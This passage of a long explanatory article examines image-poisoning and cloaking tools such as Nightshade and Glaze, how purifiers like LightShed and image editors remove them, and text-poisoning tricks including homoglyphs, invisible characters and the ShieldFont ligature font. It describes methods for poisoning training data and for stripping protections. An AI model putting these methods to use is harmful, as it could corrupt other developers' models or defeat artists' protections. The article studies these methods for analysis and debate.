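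The note compares Glaze to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful although attackers keep finding ways around them. The comparison works for pictures the artist hasn't posted yet, but not for the ones she has. An update to a virus scanner protects everything on the computer from then on, while an update to Glaze can't change the cloak on a painting that a forger has already downloaded.

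### LightShed learns what a cloak looks like

Anyone who wants to remove Nightshade's perturbations can download the tool and make as many poisoned images as they like. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) runs the public tools on ordinary pictures and uses the results to train an autoencoder. An autoencoder normally compresses a picture and rebuilds it, but this one rebuilds only the perturbation the tools added.

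LightShed works in three steps, according to the LightShed project page: it detects a cloak, works out its pattern from what it learned on the public examples, and removes it. For detection, the program measures the *entropy* of the pattern that the network returns, which is roughly how varied and unpredictable the pattern is. A clean picture should yield something close to a blank, so the program flags any picture whose pattern scores above a threshold. To purify a flagged picture x, it subtracts the estimated cloak, δ̂:

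x_clean = x − δ̂

LightShed detected 99.98% of the Nightshade pictures in the tests and didn't flag any clean ones. The University of Cambridge mentions this figure in the same sentence as the removal of the cloaks, but it applies only to detection. Foerster and colleagues separately say that LightShed purified the pictures effectively.

For a company training a base model, detection may be enough. Poisoning "dragon" in a dataset the size of LAION-Aesthetic would take an estimated 12,500 Nightshade images, and at its reported detection rate, LightShed would miss two or three. The filters that the Nightshade team tried caught fewer than half of the poisoned images. LightShed's rates come from images made with known tools, and they may be lower for a new version of a tool until someone retrains the detector. Retraining shouldn't be hard as long as the new version is also public.

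Detection also makes purification affordable. Suppose a purifier needs one second of graphics-processor time per picture. Cleaning 600 million pictures would then take about 167,000 hours, more than the roughly 150,000 hours that went into training the first Stable Diffusion. A developer with a fast detector has to clean only the flagged pictures, or can simply drop them. (Whether any company does this is a different question.)

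Whether a developer drops a poisoned picture or cleans it matters to the artist. If the developer drops it, the poison does no damage, but the work stays out of the training data, which is what many Nightshade users wanted. If the developer cleans the picture and trains on it, the artist has gained nothing. Someone who wants to mimic a particular artist's style needs her pictures, so he can't drop them and has to remove the perturbations.

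### Why cloaks leave regular traces

The detector's accuracy implies that cloaks do not look like random noise. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* examined the changes that Glaze and Nightshade make and found that they are more regular than they look and closely follow the content of the picture. When the researchers broke the pictures down into coarse and fine patterns running in different directions, the changes lay mostly along the directions that already dominated the picture, whereas random noise would have spread out evenly.

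Some of this regularity is probably unavoidable, because every cloak has to shift features in the encoder while staying faint, and similar pictures need similar changes to do this. Random changes would be harder to recognise but would affect the encoder much less. The same study suggests that designers could make cloaks less regular and spread them less evenly over the picture, but it does not establish how much protection such cloaks would keep.

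In tests, applying Glaze and Nightshade one after the other to the same picture strengthened the detectable traces instead of hiding them.

Developers can also leave the pictures as they are and change the encoder. The Glaze team had tried this and found that retraining the encoder spoiled the generator's images. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) reports a better result with an encoder trained to react less to small pixel changes and a generator fine-tuned with it on 10,000 LAION pictures. Nightshade's success rate stayed low as the researchers varied the share of poisoned pictures and the strength of the pixel changes. The new encoder also handled pictures protected with Glaze, Mist and PhotoGuard better than before. Developers who use this approach don't have to know which pictures contain a cloak.

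### Ordinary image editors as purifiers

By 2026, general image models could remove a cloak without a special program. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to models that redraw an image according to a text instruction, and asked them to remove the noise. They used open models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1, without adapting them to any protection.

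They tested six kinds of protection, but only Mist is a style cloak. Three others are watermarks, UnGANable is meant to stop people from manipulating photos of faces, and SIREN marks pictures so that their owner can later tell whether someone trained a model on them. The table shows one result for each.

| Protection | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Faces the attacker could reconstruct | 0% | 78% |
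| SIREN | Generated images traced to marked pictures | 100% | 2% |
| PRC watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 26% |
| Tree-Ring watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68% |
| VINE watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 88% |
| Mist | Imitations with Van Gogh among CLIP's top three styles | 1% | 75% |

Two of the watermarks largely survived. VINE places its changes in the broad, gradual parts of the picture, which a model is less likely to redraw than fine detail. But the pattern collected at the edges, and trimming 0.7% of the picture there destroyed it, so the principle is less promising for future cloaks than it first looked.

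The Mist result is weaker than it looks, because it comes from only 19 Van Gogh paintings and CLIP ranked Van Gogh first for only 4% of the imitations. The test also relied on CLIP and on an artist whose style every base model has already learned, and the Glaze team had earlier objected to IMPRESS on both grounds. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that a purifier called EditorClean also restored style mimicry from protected pictures by three artists, but CLIP judged the styles there too.

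Pleimling and colleagues also asked people to compare images, this time of cats. They used different tools to clean cat photos protected with Mist, then trained models on the cleaned photos. When GPT Image 1 had done the cleaning, raters preferred the resulting images to those from LightShed and noisy upscaling in at least 87% of pairs. Raters often preferred them even to images from models trained on clean photos. LightShed did badly even though the researchers used a version that its developers had supplied for Mist, and one of those developers also worked on the new study.

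This result may not hold for art. A model that redraws a cat to look cleaner and prettier does well in this test, but the same changes could erase the habits that distinguish one illustrator from another. The raters also saw no significant difference between images from clean photos and images from unpurified Mist photos. Either the sample was too small to reveal a difference or Mist had hardly protected these photos.

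The study's clearest lesson is that a forger can wait for better models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, left the PRC watermark detectable in 88% of pictures, while FLUX, from 2024, left it detectable in 26%. The newer models were also better at removing most of the other protections. People develop these models to edit pictures, so removal gets easier even if nobody works on it directly.

### Cloaks that expect purification

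A designer can try to make a cloak withstand a purifier by including the purifier when computing the cloak. Pleimling and colleagues did this for two of their six protections. With UnGANable, only about 3 of 17 faces stayed protected after purification, and with SIREN the protection still failed completely. The calculation seems to have been the problem, because the cloaks stopped improving after a few steps once it included the purifier.

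Newer work has had more success against weaker purifiers. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained a small diffusion model to produce cloaks. During training, they compressed, resized or added noise to many of the cloaked pictures and rewarded the model only for the protection that was left. An earlier tool, MetaCloak, also allows for such changes, but it has to repeat the work for every picture and takes almost 28 minutes each time, compared with about a second for the new model.

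Park and colleagues tested the new cloak on 20 artists, with four pictures each. An automatic score for how closely the imitations matched the artist's style fell from 0.38 without a cloak to 0.25 with the best older tool tested and 0.16 with the new cloak. But the new cloaks are easier to see than Glaze's. They scored 0.16 on LPIPS, or 0.12 in a fainter version, while Glaze's usual limit is 0.05. At 0.2, only about a third of the artists in the Glaze survey were still willing to post their pictures. The claim of robustness also covers only light purification. The treatments used in training did not include a generative model, which noisy upscaling and the image editors in Pleimling and colleagues' tests both use.

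Some of the same researchers applied six existing cloaks at nine strengths to 300 artworks and found that some pictures are hard to protect with any of them (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*). When they used the same cloak at the same strength on every artwork, 18% fell short of a threshold at which raters considered about half of the imitations useless. Among the quarter of artworks that were hardest to protect, 48% fell short.

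Their program, PATINA, predicts how well each cloak will protect a given picture and picks the faintest one that should be enough. This reduced the two figures to 4% and 3% at the same average visibility. PATINA also warns the artist if no cloak is likely to work, which addresses the complaint by Hönig and colleagues that artists can't check how vulnerable they are. But when the forger uses strong purification, few pictures reach the threshold with any cloak, so the artist usually gets a warning instead of protection.

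### Whether extra effort is enough

People who defend cloaks often aim for less than full protection. The title of the PhotoGuard paper, by Hadi Salman and colleagues, refers only to "raising the cost" of malicious editing. Similarly, according to the note on the Glaze site, a tool can do a lot of good even if someone eventually breaks it, because artists are suffering harm every day.

A cloak hinders some forgers more than others. Someone who downloads a portfolio and trains on it as is gets noticeably worse imitations, as the first row of Hönig and colleagues' results shows. Many forgers may well do only this, and some will move on to an artist who doesn't use a cloak. But a forger who knows about the cloak needs only free software and some patience, or an image editor and one sentence of instructions. One person could also build an easy remover and share it. A cloak therefore gives the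 least protection against someone determined to copy one particular artist.

Hönig and colleagues worry that a weak tool may persuade artists to publish work that they would otherwise have kept offline. The worry is realistic, because more than half of the artists in the Glaze survey who post online had cut back on posting or expected to. An artist who was going to post her pictures anyway loses little by cloaking them beyond some image quality and computing time, but one who posts them only because she trusts the cloak may end up worse off than with no tool at all.

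## Whether poisoning has affected Midjourney, DALL-E or other commercial generators

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which Nightshade or a similar tool damaged a commercial image generator. The companies could settle the question, because they have the training data and older versions of their models, but they have said almost nothing. When MIT Technology Review asked Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI in October 2023 how they might respond to Nightshade, none replied.

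The magazine later tried again for a long article about the University of Chicago team. It contacted the makers of DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and only OpenAI answered, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"*. A spokesperson wouldn't discuss data poisoning directly but said the company was always looking for ways to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse". 80 Level took this as a sign that the tools work, but that doesn't follow, because a company may guard against attacks that have never affected its models.

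With so little from the companies, the best evidence comes from looking at what would have to happen before artists' poison could change a commercial generator's pictures:

1. Artists post poisoned pictures.
2. The company's scraper collects them.
3. The poison survives filtering and resizing.
4. Enough of the surviving pictures attack the same concept.
5. The pixel changes mislead the company's encoder, which the artists have never seen.
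6. The company releases the damaged model instead of going back to an older one.

### Downloads and poisoned pictures

The usual evidence that artists post many poisoned images is the number of times the tools have been downloaded. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) reports more than 5 million downloads for Glaze and more than 2 million for Nightshade, and the University of Cambridge later gave a combined total of almost nine million. Only the Nightshade downloads matter much here, because Glaze's cloaks hardly affect a base model.

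An artist who downloads a poisoning tool may poison thousands of pictures or none, and may post them only on a site that blocks scrapers. The poisoned pictures that scrapers find are spread over thousands of concepts.

The download count doesn't establish whether enough poisoned pictures were posted to affect a model. As a hypothetical example, suppose one in ten of the 2 million downloads led to ten posted pictures, and one in 200 of those pictures targeted "dragon". That would make 10,000 poisoned dragon pictures, not far below the 12,500 needed to poison a model trained on LAION-Aesthetic if the 2% relation from the laboratory held. If only one download in a hundred led to ten pictures, there would be 1,000 poisoned dragon pictures, which is far too few.

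Someone could get better figures by running a detector such as LightShed over a recent public dataset and counting the Nightshade pictures for each concept. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

### What developers collect

Artists can get poisoned pictures into a training set only by posting them and waiting for a scraper, or by buying expired web domains that the dataset still links to. Commercial developers still collect pictures from the web. Wu and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 13 popular generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Nvidia's SANA. They found no concrete information about the training data or captions of three, including SDXL and FLUX. Nine of the other ten had trained at least partly on pictures from the internet. The survey didn't include Midjourney.

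The documentation shows that scraping is common, but an artist would also need to know which sites a company scraped and when. Shawn Shan told Keegan in 2023 that he wouldn't be surprised if companies stopped scraping for a while, because they probably had "way too much data" already. He expected them to start again eventually, since a model has to learn about new things. If companies did pause, some models released after Nightshade may have been trained on few pictures newer than the tool.

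Some developers avoid using pictures from the web. In 2023, Adobe and Getty Images offered generators that they said were trained only on licensed pictures. Artists' poison could reach such a model only if someone submitted it to the licensed collection. Developers can also train on *synthetic* pictures, made by other generators. Artists can't alter those, but a poisoned generator could pass its mistakes on to a model trained on its output. The developers of the leading commercial generators haven't made public how much synthetic material they have used.

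After a company scrapes a poisoned picture, its data preparation may still remove it. The filters that Shan and colleagues tried caught about half of the Nightshade samples, and later detectors caught nearly all, but outsiders don't know which filters any company uses. Shan told Keegan that companies might find ways to resist the attack and that it was "really unclear what they are doing these days".

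Resizing may weaken the poison even if nobody is looking for it. Developers usually bring pictures to a standard size before training, and shrinking a picture blends neighbouring pixels, which removes some of the poison's fine pattern. In its guide, the University of Chicago tells artists to resize pictures before running Nightshade, to get the full effect. That helps only if the artist happens to choose a size that the developer doesn't change. The guide doesn't include an estimate of how much a later resize weakens the poison, but Mist, the cloak that Liang and Wu designed, lost much of its protection when they cropped and resized the pictures.

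The poison's strength also depends on the style of the artwork. Nightshade's developers warn that its changes are easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, MediaNama reports. A cartoonist is therefore more likely than an oil painter to choose a low intensity, which weakens the poison.

### Captions written by machines

The biggest documented change since the first Nightshade tests is in the captions used for training. Early generators learned from web text that was often poor. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on DALL-E 3 was the first to state that a model improved significantly when its training captions came from a *vision-language model*, a program that describes pictures in words. Every later generator in their survey with documented training data uses such captions. OpenAI and Google have their own captioning programs, while the other developers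 use public ones.

Nightshade survives new captions much better than open mislabelling does, as the test with BLIP showed, but the artist loses some control. A developer who recaptions the pictures may never use the poison tag that the artist put in the ALT text or near the picture. If she tagged a drawing "supergirl" and the captioning program calls it "a girl in a red cape flying over a city", the poison mainly affects "girl", for which the model has far more clean pictures. Machine-written captions are also less likely to name a little-known illustrator, so a new base model should learn less about which style belongs to whom, although a forger who fine-tunes a model can add the name again.

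Wu and colleagues' attack on captioning programs also worked more than 73% of the time against commercial services from Google and Microsoft, even though the researchers had no access to the services' internal workings. The researchers then used the false captions the attack produced to poison image generators.

This work seems to be the closest anyone has come to showing that artists could poison a commercial system, but the part that failed was a captioning service, and the researchers trained the damaged generators themselves. Developers can also defend against the attack. Simple changes to the pictures before captioning undid most of its effect, although an attacker who expects those changes can prepare for them. The purifier DiffPure worked better but made the captions worse. Stanley Wu, who leads this work, told Chicago magazine that it might complement Nightshade.

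### Encoders that artists can't test

Nightshade computes its changes on an artist's computer with the same public models that Glaze uses. The most doubtful of the six conditions is probably that those changes also affect a commercial generator's secret encoder. The Nightshade paper and the later paper by Wu and colleagues differ on how well poison carries over to other models.

Encoders also weaken small changes. An encoder of the Stable Diffusion type returns a position in feature space and a measure of how uncertain that position is. *VOID* (2026), a study of cloaks against mimicry, calculated how far a one-unit change in the picture can move the position in five such encoders. The results ranged from 0.63 to 0.88 units, so all five shrink the change. Noise that the generator adds afterwards weakens it further. Stable Diffusion's third-generation encoder had the lowest value, but the first-generation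 one was almost as low, at 0.67, so newer encoders aren't clearly harder to mislead, at least by this measure. The uncertainty reacts 4 to 15 times as strongly as the position, so the cloak *VOID* proposes targets the uncertainty.

*BlurGuard* (2025) gives some evidence that pixel changes can affect newer model designs. It describes protective changes made for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, which differ substantially from the first Stable Diffusion in architecture and training. Its method beat older ones on nearly every measure. But the researchers had copies of the models they targeted, while artists have no copy of Midjourney's encoder to test their changes on. The researchers also tested whether the changes spoiled AI editing of a picture, not whether a model trained on the picture would learn the wrong thing.

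A developer can also harden the encoder without knowing exactly how the artist's tool works. The hardened encoder in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* resisted Glaze, which the researchers treated as a black box.

The effect of poisoning on the newer generators from OpenAI and Google is even harder to judge, because they combine diffusion with autoregressive parts. Many published autoregressive generators turn a picture into a series of codes from a fixed list. A small pixel change either switches a code or has no effect on it, so an attacker would have to compute the poison for the specific conversion the generator uses. OpenAI hasn't published how its generator converts pictures.

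The basic weakness probably remains, since these generators also learn what words mean from captioned pictures. If an attacker got enough pictures with the same wrong caption into the training data, the model should learn the wrong meaning whatever its design. FLUX learned wrong meanings when Wu and colleagues trained it on openly mislabelled pairs. But developers now write their own captions, so an attacker has to disguise the pictures, and Nightshade's disguise may not work on the new encoders.

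### What the absence of a known case shows

Damage on the scale of the laboratory tests would be easy to notice in a popular product. OpenAI reports 4 billion images a week. If one in a thousand shows a dog, a success rate like Nightshade's in the laboratory would spoil more than 3 million dog images a week, and people would post the results within hours. The lack of any such episode is good evidence that Nightshade hasn't seriously damaged a common concept in a released version of a leading generator.

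Poisoning is harder to detect in rare concepts. These take the fewest poisoned pictures to corrupt, but generators also draw them badly without any poison, because they were trained on few examples. If a generator draws a basilisk that looks like a chicken, a user will probably assume the model had too little training data. Even a researcher who noticed that pictures of basilisks had got worse between two versions couldn't tell whether the cause was poison, a new filter or a change in the captions.

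The public also sees only the models that companies release. If a company found in testing that Nightshade had corrupted a concept and went back to its older weights, the company would lose time and money, but the released product would show no sign of the poisoning. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a company would have little reason to announce it.

Poisoners need to succeed with only one of many thousands of concepts, but this improves their odds less than it might seem, because some obstacles affect all concepts at once. If Nightshade doesn't mislead Midjourney's encoder, it fails for every concept, and a good detector removes poisoned images whichever concept they target.

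The evidence suggests that artists' data poisoning has probably had little or no effect on the images that leading commercial generators produce. The attack may still be possible, though, and companies may have had to spend money to prevent it.

### Raising the price of scraping

Nightshade's makers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that paying artists for licences becomes a realistic alternative. They say they don't aim to break models. The Week quotes one of them likening the tool to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge.

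For this to work, the extra cost has to be large compared with the price of a licence. A rough calculation suggests that screening alone isn't expensive enough. The figures for the first Stable Diffusion imply a rate of about $4 per hour of processor time. At that rate, if screening took one second per picture, 600 million pictures would cost some $670,000 to screen, or about a tenth of a cent each. Licensing them at only 10 cents each would cost $60 million.

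Poison that gets past the screening could cost much more, because it might spoil an expensive training run. The expected loss would match the $60 million in licence fees only if the company faced about a 60% chance of losing a $100 million run. A company can avoid most of that loss by keeping older weights and testing new models during training. These prices are invented, except for the processor time, and the comparison is more favourable to artists if licences are very cheap or if a company needs them for only a small part of its data.

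Shan told Keegan that if companies detect the poisoned pictures and discard them, "in some sense, we also win", because the artists never wanted them in the training data. On this view, Nightshade gives companies a selfish reason to respect artists' wishes to opt out.

This success works against the larger goal of pushing companies towards licensing. If companies can easily find and drop poisoned pictures, the artists who use Nightshade get their opt-out, but the companies can go on scraping everyone else's work at almost no extra cost. To change that, the poison has to be hard to find, so that any scraped picture might be dangerous to train on. The University of Chicago seems to have this larger goal in mind when it advises against marking pictures as Nightshaded, since a picture that developers filter out "fails its purpose". An artist who wants only to keep her work out of the training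 data might do better to label it openly as Nightshaded.

There is little evidence so far that Nightshade has changed how companies get their data. Adobe and Getty announced their licensed generators before the Nightshade software came out, and Shan himself attributed AI companies' greater caution in 2023 to the lawsuits against them. He had noticed, for instance, that OpenAI's new model would not imitate artists unless they were born long ago. Lawsuits and poisoning may well reinforce each other, but nobody has separated their effects.

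### Who suffers from the poison

TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* warns that the wider movement to poison AI carries a huge risk of collateral damage. Among image generators, small open projects are most at risk, because a volunteer group that updates a public model with pictures from the web may have none of the detectors, licences or repeated training runs that a large company can afford.

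The laboratory results make this worry more serious. Nightshade worked best when a developer updated an open model with a known encoder on about 100,000 new image-text pairs, which is much closer to what a small project does than to how a company trains a new commercial model. The tool may therefore be least effective against the companies that artists are most angry about.

Some artists would consider small projects legitimate targets, because these projects also scrape pictures without permission and forgers usually build their imitations on open models. A volunteer group can protect itself by training on pictures whose contributors have agreed to that use, or by running a public detector before it trains.

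Hönig and colleagues worry about a false sense of safety, which could also affect artists who use Nightshade. According to MediaNama, Nightshade's developers expect companies to find ways around it. Headlines that present a vague company statement as proof of success could lead artists to believe that companies won't.

Artists may also confuse what the two tools do. The Belgian illustrator Kim Van Deun told Chicago magazine that she prefers Nightshade for work she posts online because she expects it to have more effect, but only Glaze is meant to protect her against style mimicry. An artist can apply both, but the guide says they interfere with each other somewhat and recommends running Nightshade first. The laboratory was working on a combined version in 2025.

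Businesses could use the method too. Shan and colleagues mention that a carmaker could poison the concept "luxury cars" so that generators draw its own brand, and that a film studio could make generators replace its characters with generic ones. When asked about such uses, Shan compared them to copy protection, which companies have also misused. He told Keegan that some side effects were worth it because artists now have so little power. Chicago magazine reports that entertainment companies have already approached the laboratory about protecting their work.

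### Whether poisoning is legal and fair

No court seems to have ruled on whether artists may poison their own pictures. In a blog post about Nightshade, the software company HubSpot found no direct precedent and expects that a developer who sued would compare the tool to a computer virus. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, an academic article that HubSpot cites, suggests that data poisoning could violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One part of that law makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program or information and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorization.

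A picture is information, and someone who runs Nightshade on it would struggle to deny intending to affect a model. The other legal elements are less clear. The artist posts the picture on her own website, and the company's scraper copies it, perhaps despite a request not to. Unlike a virus, a poisoned picture contains no program, and it has no effect until a developer chooses to train on it. A court would have to decide whether worse output from a model counts as damage to a computer. It would also be difficult to show that one artist's 30 pictures caused any of the decline.

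An article that SoylentNews reposted in April 2026 likewise calls the legal position of individual poisoners unclear and says that US or UK computer misuse laws might apply. It also says that interfering with a model would probably break the AI company's terms of service. Those terms should matter only to people who have agreed to them, for instance by opening an account, and many artists who use Nightshade have not. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures to prevent and detect poisoning, but ordinary image generators don't normally fall into that category.

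The same article asks whether poisoning could be justified as civil disobedience, meaning deliberate lawbreaking in protest against a serious injustice. Its examples include Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus, and hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls during a labour dispute. The French article *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime* makes a similar case for the artists, arguing that companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars take people's work without asking or paying, that the law is slow to respond, and that creators have decided to stop waiting.

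The comparison with Parks is weak in one respect. She broke the rule openly, and many philosophers consider openness essential to civil disobedience because it makes the act an appeal to the public. Nightshade works best when nobody knows which pictures contain it, so the salt in the sugar bowl is a closer match. If poisoning turns out to be legal, artists may not need the idea of civil disobedience at all. They could say that they are free to alter their own pictures and that nobody has to train on them.

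The hot sauce comparison leaves out the generator's users. Only the thief eats the stolen lunch, but a poisoned model also gives wrong pictures to customers who had no part in the scraping. For most of them, getting a cat instead of a dog is a minor nuisance, and many artists would say it hardly compares with losing a livelihood. That argument is harder to make when volunteers on a hobby project lose months of work, especially if the companies the artists were targeting have already filtered out the poison.

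## How poisoning text differs from poisoning images

Writers have the same complaint against AI companies as illustrators, and lists of anti-AI tools now recommend a tool for writers that sounds similar to Nightshade. *AI NEEDS OUR DATA TO SURVIVE*, a Substack post by SugarRhi~ (2026), suggests Nightshade for photographers and artists and a web font called ShieldFont for writers. The two tools have little in common technically, because Nightshade relies on a property of pictures that prose doesn't have.

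### Why nobody can nudge a word

Nightshade can make a picture of a cat look like a dog to an AI model because the picture has hundreds of thousands of colour values, and tiny changes to many of them add up without anyone noticing.

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model turns each token into a row of numbers, and a program can calculate how those numbers would have to change to mislead the model, much as it does with pixels. But published text can't carry a slight change to those numbers, because every token has to come from the list, and even the nearest alternative is a different piece of text.

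Someone who wants a model to learn about a cat from the sentence "The dog slept by the fire" could replace "dog" with "cat", but every reader would see the cat. Replacing it with "hound" might escape notice, but the model would learn much the same thing as before. The sentence has only six words, so it has no room for the thousands of tiny changes that can add up in an image. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes the same dilemma, in which a method for text has to disrupt what the model learns while leaving the meaning intact for people.

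The way language models train makes this harder still. An image generator learns from a picture and a caption, and Nightshade hides a contradiction between the two. A language model that trains on plain web text has no caption. It learns to predict each token from the ones before it by reducing the error

−(1/T) Σ log f_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where T is the number of tokens and f_θ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The text is its own answer key. A model can therefore learn a falsehood from a page only if the stored text contains it or implies it. Anyone who wants to hide the falsehood from readers has to make the screen show something other than what the file contains.

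### One sentence, three disguises

Unicode, the standard that computers use for text, gives every character a number. The Latin o (U+006F) and the Cyrillic o (U+043E) look the same but have different numbers, as *Occluded Oculus* (2026) explains in describing ways to disguise an author's style. Unicode also has zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen and can sit in the middle of a word. A special font can display a different word from the one stored.

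The table shows each trick applied to the dog sentence. *Normalising* means deleting invisible characters and replacing look-alikes with ordinary letters. The last column is for a scraper that opens the page as a browser would and runs text recognition on a screenshot.

| Change to "dog" | Reader sees | Simple scraper collects | After normalising | From a screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with "cat" | cat | cat | cat | cat |
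| Use a Cyrillic o | dog | an unfamiliar string | dog, if the program knows the look-alike | dog |
| Insert an invisible character | dog | a broken word | dog | dog |
| Store "cat", show "dog" with a font | dog | cat | cat | dog |

Look-alike and invisible characters disrupt how text is split into tokens. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) cites a finding that altering 10% of the characters changed the tokens 70% of the time. If the word "dog" is altered this way in a training sentence, the model receives an odd string in its place. The model probably learns less about dogs, but it doesn't learn to confuse them with cats. At best, these tricks keep the model from learning from the text.

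They may not even do that, because the surrounding words often reveal which character was meant. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) looks for ways to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. It found that the most popular language models recognise many look-alikes but miss some, including a version of the digit 7 that Google's Gemini failed to identify. However, the paper tested finished models reading a question, which is little evidence of what a model would learn from such text in training.

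Invisible characters don't always stay invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) displayed 235 candidates in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet, kept only 130, and warns that some of those may show up in other programs. Writers can already install *AI Shield*, a WordPress plugin that puts such characters inside words on their websites. The check recommended in its instructions, pasting the text into a site that reveals hidden characters, confirms that the characters are there but not that they affect any model.

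A developer can delete zero-width characters with one line of code, although some languages, such as Persian, need them for correct spelling. Look-alike characters are harder to undo. According to *Adversarial-Text Defense*, the documentation for the text-cleaning program translit, a lookup table restored only about 35% of the altered words in real phishing messages, while a model that also considered the context restored about 96%. The Unicode list on which such tables rely lacks most of the look-alikes that researchers have found. A writer who uses rare ones can therefore defeat a simple table, but not a developer who runs a small language model over the page.

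Running text recognition on a screenshot gets around both tricks. The Eclectic Light Company's *The revenge of Unicode* (2024), written by the maker of a tool that swaps in look-alike characters, reports that Apple's text recognition did an excellent job on screenshots of disguised text. The maker still thinks his tool is useful, because few people would bother with screenshots and processing a whole crawl this way takes a lot of computing power.

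### A test on models in training

In *ExpShield*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text with hidden additions. They wanted to stop a model from memorising one person's text and repeating it word for word, and said they did not aim to make the model worse.

Their method builds on the finding that a model memorises a text mainly through its outlier tokens, which are unusually hard to predict. The program inserts invisible characters near these tokens, or extra text that the page's style settings hide from readers. It also creates artificial outliers to draw the model away from the real text. The program keeps all the original characters on the page and can add only up to a set limit.

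To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues rank a large set of texts by how predictable a model finds them, with the most predictable first. They do this for a model that has trained on the text in question and for one that hasn't, and calculate

exploitation = ln(rank without training on the text) − ln(rank after training on it)

If training moves a text from 1,000th place to 10th, the exploitation is ln(100), or about 4.6. Zero means the text is no more exposed than if the model had never seen it. With a moderate number of insertions, exploitation stayed close to zero. In a harder test, an attacker had already tampered with the model to make it memorise more. A program that guesses whether a text was in the training data then scored 0.95 on unprotected text and 0.55 on protected text, where random guessing would score 0.5.

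The largest model in these tests had 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Liu and colleagues also assume that the developer ignores crawling rules but doesn't try to remove the insertions. They argue that thorough removal takes effort and increases the developer's legal risk. That may be true for text hidden by style settings, but many developers routinely clean up odd characters, whoever wrote the text.

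### Fonts that store the wrong words

ShieldFont, by the creative studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype, swaps whole words rather than individual characters. It uses *ligatures*, a standard font feature that normally joins letters such as f and i into one shape. ShieldFont uses them to display one word in place of another, so the page's code can contain "potato" while the browser shows "horse". In an example from SoylentNews' *Open source project fools AI scrapers with poisoned font*, a person reads "good luck reading this, you useless robot" while a scraper collects "good comfort reading this, you yellow barrier".

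The dictionary has nearly 12,000 word pairs, sorted into about 250 groups so that plural nouns replace plural nouns and past-tense verbs replace past-tense verbs. Normalising the text can't repair it, because every stored word is an ordinary word with ordinary spelling. If a scraper reads only the code, ShieldFont makes the model learn something different from what a person sees, as Nightshade does with pixels.

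The makers' own tests, however, show that most of the altered text would not reach a model. Business Standard's *Can text-native web fonts protect websites from AI companies scraping data?* reports that the font changed 24.4% of the words on a page. The makers ran six public scraping systems, which rejected more than 90% of the pages that would otherwise have passed their quality checks. On the pages that still passed, 19.4% of the words carried a false meaning. According to TechSpot, 55.8% of shielded passages no longer made their original factual claim.

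The high rejection rate should suit writers who want to stay out of training sets, but it means little poisoned text gets in. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* quotes the makers of ShieldFont as saying "we do not claim it damages the model that trains on it". Nobody seems to have published a test of a model trained on ShieldFont pages, so popular lists that compare the font with Nightshade do so based on the idea alone, without results like those of Shan and colleagues.

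The choice of word pairs also creates a conflict for anyone who does want to poison a model. If thousands of sites used the same pairs, "potato" would appear repeatedly in training sentences about riding, and the errors would add up. But the font file contains the full list of pairs, and the makers recovered every pair from their own file without an error, so a scraper with the shared list can decode all those sites. Private pairs for each site are harder to decode in bulk, but then the errors differ between sites and should mostly cancel out, as they do when different artists' cloaks have different target styles.

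Text recognition also recovers the real words, though some other fonts are designed to prevent this. Dezeen's *Decoy Font protects messages from being read by AI* (2026) describes letters with two layers, a thin sharp outline and a blurred dark shape, that spell different messages. People can switch between the messages by squinting or stepping back, while chatbots tend to misread the picture. Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* mentions Ghost Font, which hides words in moving static and works only as a video or animation. These fonts may work for short messages, but few people would want to read long texts in them.

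### What the tricks cost disabled readers

Nightshade doesn't affect blind visitors, because their screen readers read out an image's ALT text, which stays accurate. Text tools falsify the stored text that screen readers rely on, so without special treatment a screen reader would read ShieldFont's decoy words aloud. Qazinform's *A new font was created to protect online writing from AI* reports that the font hides shielded text from screen readers by default, so blind readers don't hear the false sentences but get no text at all. A trial feature gives them the real words, but it is slow and doesn't fully meet web accessibility standards. Anything that makes the real words available to a screen reader may also make them available to a scraper written to collect them.

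Sighted people can lose out too. A commenter with poor eyesight on Hackaday's *ShieldFont* (2026) reported setting the browser to show every page in one fixed font at high magnification. Anyone who overrides a page's font, as many people with dyslexia do, sees the decoy words with no explanation. Search engines, translation programs and copy-and-paste pick up the decoys as well. A writer who depends on search traffic or has disabled readers would lose a lot by using this defence, which one screenshot can defeat.

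### Four different aims

Poisoned text, like Nightshade's poisoned images, can get into training data because anyone can publish a page that a scraper may collect. Someone who doesn't mind readers seeing the poison can write it in ordinary text, without special characters or fonts. Its content depends on what they want the model to do.

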